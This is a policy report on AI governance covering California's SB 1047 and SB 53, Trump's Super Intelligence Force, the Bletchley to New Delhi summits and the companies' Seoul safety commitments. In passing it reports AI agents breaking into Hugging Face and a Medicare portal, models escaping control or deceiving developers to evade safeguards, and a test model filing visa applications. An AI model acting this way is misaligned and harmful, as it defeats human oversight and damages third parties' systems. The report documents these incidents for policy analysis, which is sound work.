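In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down fully, and would have barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google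 and Meta opposed it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, so a small model in a hospital or a power grid might escape the rules. He also worried that it would give the public a false sense of security. The same day, he announced that he had asked three experts to help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill that August.

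The group published a draft for comment in March 2025. Its reviewers included Bengio and two people who had testified in the Senate the previous September, Helen Toner and David Evan Harris. Another reviewer was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting predictions of catastrophe. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill.

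The group's standard of evidence mattered more than its view of any particular danger. In medicine, policymakers can often wait for randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues considered the science of testing AI too immature for that, so they also relied on simulations, historical cases and careful reasoning about where the technology was going. If regulators could act only on harms they had already observed, they could never act to prevent extinction. The draft gave the example of nuclear weapons, since nobody needs to watch one explode to know it would do enormous damage.

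A sceptic could reply that physicists understood the bomb far better than anyone understands a future AI system, and that such a loose standard might justify almost any fear. The group dealt with this partly by choosing modest remedies. It said experts disagree about the probability of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", and proposed rules that would produce better evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify".

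Three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to add transparency requirements. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and the law took effect in January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The working group's principles | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers write, follow and publish a safety protocol | More public information about models and safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it |
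| Outside checks | Compulsory yearly audits | Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part; no compulsory audit |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | A reporting system for harm after release | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who is covered | Set by computing power and cost | Thresholds that officials can revise | Set by computing power, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; yearly review |
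| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk; shutdown ability | Not among the eight principles | No ban on release |

SB 53 closely follows the working group's recommendations, and the legislature's findings at the start of the bill reuse some of the group's sentences almost word for word. But lawmakers did not adopt everything, and before the final vote they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for relying on size, yet he signed SB 53, which still uses computing power to decide which models it covers. The working group had given him a reason to accept such thresholds by calling them imperfect but necessary.

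SB 53 covers loss of control narrowly. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause. The FRONTIER Act later used nearly the same numbers. A loss of control that hurts nobody does not by itself have to be reported to the state. The Hugging Face attack injured no one, so OpenAI could argue that it fell outside the loss-of-control clause. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it exempts only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was about hacking, so this clause might have applied, but only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

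The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but cannot use SB 53 to stop a company from releasing a model merely because it is dangerous. A company that published a framework accepting a high risk of extinction, and then followed it, would be obeying the law. Critics and other governments could react to the published framework, but only if they had time.

### Would SB 53 have passed without the report?

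Parts of SB 53 would probably have existed without the group's report, since the law's main provisions did not originate with the group. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener had put the last two into SB 53 by the end of February 2025, before the group published its draft report.

Bommasani and colleagues noted that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were also considering bills that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. New York's legislature passed its version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, a few days before the California group finished. Some form of transparency law would probably have reached an American governor's desk that year even without the California group's work.

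The report had more effect on what Newsom could sign. He had just vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, and approving another bill by the same senator on the same subject would have looked like a retreat. The report let him present SB 53 as the product of expert advice he had requested. From the report, Wiener could also tell what the governor would probably accept. Wiener left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, the part companies had fought hardest.

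The report may have helped Newsom explain his decision more than it changed his mind. He chose the group's leaders after the veto, and one of them had opposed the bill, so he may already have preferred transparency to restrictions on release. Lobbying also mattered. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which threatened the other companies much less than the vetoed bill had. Still, without the report, California would probably have passed a whistleblower law in 2025 and argued about transparency for at least another year.

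### Does the mandate decide the answer?

Each group's recommendations matched the subject it was asked about. The two American security commissions recommended that the United States compete, and California's group recommended guardrails. A commission that studies trade with China will find it hard to conclude that the main danger is an American laboratory, because the risks from American laboratories are outside its subject.

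The texts do not fit this pattern perfectly. Schmidt's commission wanted rigorous testing of military AI, a clear American commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and talks with Russia and China on how AI might destabilise a crisis. These measures would limit a race, though they were not the commission's main message. France's commission had an economic mandate and still recommended spending heavily to catch up, so generals and intelligence officials are not the only people who want to compete. California's group did not have to consider whether its proposals would help China, because a state has no foreign policy.

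The US–China commission did not discuss extinction risk when it recommended the programme. It was concerned that China would get AGI first.

Mandates also limit what commissions cover. The California group concentrated on frontier models, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had not covered AI's effects on work or data centres' effects on the environment. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a mandate from that of membership, especially as the same people usually set the mandate and choose the members. Newsom, for example, could have asked Russell to lead the group if he had wanted a licensing system.

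### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the newest American body, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October 2026, days after six companies signed the White House accord. It combines a security mandate with questions about control. Despite its name, the force deals with AI in general, because Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. An official who promises to lead in "super intelligence" may therefore mean better chatbots, not the machines that Sanders's bill would ban.

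Congress did not create the force, which appears to rest on the president's general authority over federal agencies. It has a charter but no evident power to issue rules or fines. Trump did not say what powers it would have when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking authorisation from Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The lack of authorisation makes the force easier for a president to dissolve or ignore, but it also allowed the group to start work within two weeks.

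Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. His three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, adds that Vice President JD Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks advise from outside government. The law on open meetings exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, so public access to the force's papers may depend on whether Rice and Sacks count as members.

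Under its charter, the force must plan for AI threats to society while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Clayton told reporters that "the risk of not being first is high", and Riley notes that he had rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. In that respect, the force resembles the earlier security commissions.

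But the task force's remit also includes the California group's concerns. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Extinction is not a named subject, though a serious study of model control could hardly avoid covering what happens when control fails.

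Clayton said in an interview that Sacks will lead that study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks was suspicious of Coxon's warning in September, but a sceptic can write a fair assessment and might persuade Republicans who would ignore Bengio. Publishing the study's evidence would help, because others could then check how it treated the arguments Sacks dislikes.

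The force set up three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches. The leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

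The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations that involve AI and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open such a case or seek charges. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* points out that this could slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to lobby. The department's memorandum emphasizes foreign states, criminals and fraud much more than a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

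By early December the force's clearest result was a timetable for the accord, which makes it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do. By the end of 2026 each would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for preventing its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

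The force has only until 12 February 2027, the end of its 120 days, to deliver its report. Democrats will chair the committees in the Congress that receives it.

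## What did governments agree at each AI summit?

National bodies such as the Super Intelligence Force can do little about a dangerous model trained abroad. Governments have taken up that problem at four international AI summits: Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi, more than three times as many countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

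### How a summit text is made

The host government picks the theme and drafts a declaration. Officials from other countries negotiate the wording before the summit, and their leaders or ministers endorse it there, usually without renegotiating it. The declaration is not a treaty, so parliaments do not ratify it and courts cannot enforce it.

Most of this happens early, as records from Paris show. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the summit's working group, says that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months seeking agreement on how to govern AI. EU member states then voted on the summit statement in writing. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the deadline moved twice and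 that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. It calls the text an "NBI" (non-binding instrument). The version sent to delegations the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differed only by a small change to its title. A government that still disliked the text when its leader reached Paris could refuse to sign, but it had little chance of changing the wording.

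Negotiations sometimes overrun. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that delegates expected the declaration on a Friday but got it late on the Saturday, after the summit had ended. Countries can also join a declaration later, as New Zealand did when it added its name to the Bletchley declaration almost a year after it was issued.

The summit agreements bind nobody, so the strength of each commitment depends largely on its verb. Governments "resolve" to do something four times in the Bletchley text and "take note" of something six times in the New Delhi text. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without promising to support it. The summits also leave out military AI. A footnote in the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025),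 published by the French presidency, limits it to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Chaired by | United Kingdom | South Korea and the United Kingdom | France and India | India |
| Host's main aim | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Investment, and AI in the public interest | Wider access to AI and its benefits |
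| Who endorsed | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Bletchley countries missing | – | From the ministers' text: Brazil, China, Ireland | Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK, the US | Nigeria, Türkiye |

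### Catastrophe and control at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the Bletchley summit to work out the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) put the opportunities first and promised to keep people safe while countries seized those opportunities.

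The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) centres on the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The governments said this harm could come from people misusing the models or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction, and neither did the governments at any later summit. They also included a paragraph on bias, privacy and other present harms that critics of the summit often overlooked.

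The governments then agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ from country to country. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

China endorsed all of this. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss testing models, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The same group of ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

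South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, wanted to place innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Asia Business Daily describes a discussion of how to reduce the risks of AI while getting the most out of it and sharing the benefits. The leaders met by video, and ministers met the next day. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reports that representatives of 19 countries attended the ministers' meeting, although 27 countries signed the ministers' statement. China, Brazil and Ireland are not among the 27, and the published texts do not explain why.

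The Seoul ministers' statement has the most detailed wording on control from any of the four summits, while the leaders' declaration does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. In the copy in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without a person's permission. They also list the risk of a model helping non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons.

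Mentioning both capability and propensity was useful, because a model that can deceive its overseers is much less worrying if it has no tendency to do so. The ministers admitted that they needed more evidence about systems that act with little human direction, and the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 provided some of that evidence.

### Why the US and Britain refused to sign in Paris

France renamed the event the "AI Action Summit" and widened it to cover jobs, culture, energy and investment. It invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 leaders, executives, researchers and artists, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* by GovAI, a research group in Oxford. GovAI still expected safety to be a core part of the programme, under the heading "Trust".

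Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on extreme risks from AI, described the Paris summit differently in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He reports that an opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Participating organisations hurriedly moved their presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks to hotels around the city, and discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room. The main stage featured €109 billion of private investment for France and a €200 billion European fund.

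Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the safety work to continue, so he isn't neutral, but the statement supports what he says. The only risks it mentions are "the risks of AI to information integrity", and it has nothing on loss of control. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but didn't add to them.

China and India signed the Paris summit statement, but published lists and counts of the signatories differ. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French release of 11 February has 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, and also includes organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable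 AI* (2025) gave a total of 61.

The British government said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The United States had other objections. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and attacked countries that wanted regulation he considered burdensome. RUSI reports that many people speculated that the language on diversity and inclusion was also a reason for the American refusal.

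The Times reported during the summit that the US had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk, but it welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use and refers to the UN several times. If the report is right, France was evidently willing to lose the US signature over the environment and the UN. There is no sign that it tried to keep existential risk in the statement.

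### Who endorsed what in New Delhi?

India wanted to spread access to AI beyond the few countries that build it. Oneindia (2026) reported more than 500,000 attendees and over $250 billion in investment pledges. Fortune describes hopes that the summit would help middle powers shape the technology and keep its benefits from going only to a few American and Chinese companies.

Counts of the governments that endorsed the declaration differ because more kept joining. India's technology minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which gives the widely quoted total of 88. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). *AI Impact Summit Declaration,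 New Delhi* (2026), on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89 names. The longest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), includes 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, for a total of 92. It is undated, but the addition to the 91 is Colombia, which must have joined after the 24 February announcement.

Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel. The United States and Britain also endorsed it, a year after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement.

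Governments that disagree on many issues could agree on this text because it requires very little of them. Its main elements are a charter, shared libraries of tools, playbooks and guiding principles. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. In the clause closest to frontier risk, the governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They then recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They do not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or weapons.

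### Are "risk" and "safety" really absent?

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, claimed that the New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety". The table counts every appearance of the two words in the body of each main declaration's official text, leaving out titles and lists of countries. "Risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk", but "safe" does not count as "safety".

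| Main declaration | Length in words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Catastrophic" | "Risk" and "safety" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | About 1,135 | 18 | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| Seoul (leaders) | About 680 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Paris | About 800 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| New Delhi | About 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bologa is right, and the New Delhi text also lacks the words "safe", "harm", "danger" and "threat". The only drawback of AI that the governments name directly is its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

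The totals make the decline look smoother than it was. Relative to its length, the Seoul declaration uses "safety" slightly more often than Bletchley's, and the use of "risk" declined first. But about half of the uses of "safety" in Seoul are in names, such as those of AI safety institutes and the Bletchley summit. In Paris, two of the four uses refer to what earlier summits had done.

Counting only the main declarations also understates Seoul's attention to risk. The table leaves out the ministers' statement, which uses "risk" more than 20 times. Bologa describes Seoul as the point where the summits moved beyond frontier labs to how countries use AI. That fits the leaders' text but is hard to reconcile with the ministers' discussion of models that copy themselves without permission.

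A word count shows what officials were willing to put in front of their leaders, though not whether a government will do what it endorsed. By February 2026, officials would not include even a general sentence about risk.

### Why safety receded

The change started before Trump's election in November 2024. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. France wanted investment, as its own AI commission had urged in March 2024. A summit on safety had suited Sunak because he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, has a huge number of potential AI users and few companies at the frontier.

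Host interests therefore best explain the start of the change, but they don't explain why no other government restored the subject later. The new American administration probably mattered there. The US had endorsed Bletchley and both Seoul texts under President Biden, but under Trump it refused to sign the Paris statement, which hardly mentioned safety. A host that wanted an American signature then had an obvious reason not to ask for stronger safety language. India got that signature, but without the negotiating drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the Americans asked for anything to be removed or India never included it.

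Developing countries had reasonable demands. In a speech published on the United Nations website, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and complained that most developing nations were "left out in the cold". Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and twelve endorsed New Delhi's. The demands of developing countries explain why access, skills and affordable computing power came into the texts. Meeting those demands does not seem to have required taking safety out, since the Bletchley declaration had covered both catastrophic harm and the digital divide in the same two pages.

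Rivalry between the US and China makes agreement on safety harder but doesn't rule it out. It gave the US a reason to put speed first, and Vance used his Paris speech to warn against working with China. The rivalry was still growing in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But the two countries were already rivals in 2023, when both accepted the word "catastrophic". The only summit texts they both endorsed are Bletchley's, which has the most about risk, and New Delhi's, which has the least.

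The hosts seem to have begun the move away from safety, and the new American government seems to have made it hard to reverse. The other two causes had more influence on what replaced safety than on its disappearance.

### A lost purpose, or a fairer agenda?

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the Paris summit had dropped the task set for the series at Bletchley. Other forums, including the UN, the G20 and the OECD, already dealt with AI's wider effects and with sharing its benefits. The summits had been unusual in taking seriously the possibility that companies would build AGI. If they stopped doing that, they would mostly repeat the other forums' work.

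The case for the later summits is that the Bletchley agenda reflected the worries of rich countries. A government whose schools lack electricity has good reason to care more about affordable AI than about models it will never build. On this view, the agenda became fairer when more countries helped set it.

The New Delhi summit reached many more governments, but they gained little from its declaration. They took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on access to AI, and the text does not commit any country to paying for computing power or sharing it. Fortune found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and some people who had hoped for a real shift in who governs AI left with mixed feelings. Present harms also got little attention. The New Delhi text does not mention discrimination, fraud or surveillance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of present harms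 was muted in Paris as well.

Fairness can also be an argument for keeping catastrophic risk on the agenda. An engineered pandemic would reach Mozambique as well as California, but Mozambique has no power to subpoena OpenAI. A summit is one of the few places where countries that have no frontier AI developers can make requests of the governments of countries that do. Both judgements are partly right, because although more countries took part in the later summits, there was less discussion of the risks that could harm those countries.

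### What happened to the plan for shared risk thresholds?

At the Seoul summit, ministers made a promise specific enough to check. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The ministers' "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, nine months later.

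For example, governments could have agreed that a model crosses the line if, in a standard test, it helps untrained people complete most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. That result would then have counted as crossing the line in London, Seoul and Washington. A developer could not have avoided the rule by moving between countries that had agreed to it.

The ministers named the ability to help with weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities to examine. They also listed factors to consider, including a model's safeguards and how people were likely to use it, but they still had to set the thresholds.

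Governments had planned at Seoul to propose thresholds, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions them. By mid-2026, South Korea, China and lawmakers in the United States had turned to a cruder measure, computing power, to identify the models that need more oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report*. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, suggested a range of about 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations as an international reference point.

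Even if governments adopted that number, it would not be the threshold the ministers had in mind, because it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do. It may help regulators choose which models to inspect, but they would still have to test what those models can do. Developers have written thresholds based on capabilities into their own safety frameworks, so in practice each company sets its own thresholds.

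The ministers promised only a plan and an ambition, so they could say that they never broke their word. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 and did several of the things on the Seoul list, governments still had not agreed on the level at which such behaviour should make a company stop.

### Proposals to reform the summits

Part of the problem was that nobody was responsible for following up on the thresholds. The team that organised Seoul did not organise Paris, and the new host had other priorities. Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed a more permanent structure. The memo came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and had 30 authors, including Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and Chinese institutions. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

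They wanted the summits to focus on advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful of their time, because no other forum did. They pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they thought had succeeded partly because its subject was narrow. Wider programmes like the French one could draw the summits into general arguments about technology, such as how to regulate social media.

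| | How the summits have worked | What the memo proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The host decides whom to invite | Track 1, on governing advanced AI, for leading AI countries and companies; Track 2, on AI in the public interest, for a wider group |
| Agenda | The host decides | A committee of Track 1 countries keeps a plan for several years; the host sets the agenda for Track 2 |
| Staff | Each host puts together its own team | A small permanent unit works beside the host's team |
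| Continuity | Informal | The previous, current and next hosts work together as a "troika" |
| Choice of host | Informal | Track 1 countries bid and vote two years ahead, with rotation between regions where feasible |
| Meetings | A main summit, with a smaller one in Seoul | A summit every year, with technical and ministerial meetings in between to check progress |

Countries could join Track 1 based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over leading developers. If only countries could be members, companies might attend as observers.

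Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that a separate track for advanced AI could create artificial divisions. The plan is also open to a political objection, because only Track 1 countries could host a summit or choose the hosts. The countries Guterres called "have-nots" would have their own track but little say in how the series runs, which would bring back much of the imbalance the New Delhi summit was meant to correct.

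Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed. He thought combining extreme risks, growth and social harms in one event again would be a mistake because it would weaken the results on each. He preferred a separate process on security risks, led at first by the countries with the most expertise. He also thought the Trump administration would accept a narrow process more easily because it would not require broad regulation. But presidents rarely attend separate technical talks, and their presence is a large part of why companies and ministries prepare for a summit.

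Under the memo's proposal, hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host with no interest in loss of control could still leave it out of the results. But a permanent secretariat could at least have put the missing thresholds on the agenda for Paris, where France would have had to drop them openly.

Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They welcomed the growth in participation and the announcement of hosts up to 2028, but found that the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and temporary staff. They again recommended two tracks, a lasting secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings, so that a bigger public event would not crowd out work on frontier AI. Their central recommendations had made almost no progress, though planning now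 happens two years ahead, without the vote they wanted.

### What is planned for Geneva and the Emirates

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, to shape the programme and recruit senior participants.

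The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, a yearly UN event on practical uses of AI. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This is close to what Velasco and colleagues want, though Switzerland's published plans do not include their two tracks. Rösti has also called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" approach, as quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

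Preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit began with an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026 and an open call for written contributions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). More events will follow under the name "Road to Geneva". Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and that the government has said sponsors must not have undue influence.

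The Swiss plans mention safety again, but in connection with the use of AI. OpenAI was still testing or developing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, so an agenda limited to safe use could miss the stage at which the most serious incidents of 2026 took place. The Swiss government published its priorities in August, before the alarm that September, and left room for new developments. Geneva will be the first summit in the series since those incidents, which gives Gianotti a much better opportunity to raise loss of control than the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had.

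The United Arab Emirates is due to take over as host in 2028. It has endorsed a text at each of the four summits, including the Seoul ministers' statement on models that evade human oversight. It is also spending heavily on data centres. Bologa expects the countries that can offer computing power, training and finance to set the agenda from now on, and the Emirates fits that description better than any previous host.

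## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Governments never agreed on the shared risk thresholds they discussed in Seoul, but sixteen companies promised at the same summit to set their own. Most leading developers have since published the safety frameworks they promised. But by July 2026, four of the largest had weakened the commitment that matters most for existential risk, which is to hold back a model they cannot make safe enough.

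### What the companies signed in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight clauses (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

| Clause | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
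| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain the choice, and check whether a model has crossed them |
| III | Explain which safeguards will keep the risk within the thresholds |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
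| VI | Follow clauses I to V, and assign people and money to the work |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and share more with its government "as appropriate" |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and whether it follows the framework |

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

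Clause IV is the most demanding. It covers development as well as release, so a company might have to stop training an unreleased model. But the company chooses the threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note does not name an assessor.

The commitments also allow the companies' approaches to all eight clauses to "evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. Some flexibility made sense in 2024, when nobody had much experience with such tests. But it makes a breach hard to prove, because a company that abandons a clause can say that its approach has evolved.

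The sixteen original signatories included the large American developers, Zhipu AI of China (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI and MiniMax of China and the American companies Magic and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. In the government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulation would have to accompany it.

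### Who published a framework?

It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether the framework is good or the company follows it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, first released in November 2025, that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework.

The count comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and keeps a list of the frameworks. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published frameworks and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A generous count would include both and reach fourteen,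 but the commitments require a framework for severe risks, and IBM's summary is not one.

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Early in 2025, METR listed eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI but nothing yet from Nvidia. About half of the signatories therefore had a finished document around the time of the deadline. Nvidia had published its framework by March, when METR (2025) compared all twelve. xAI did not finish its framework until August.

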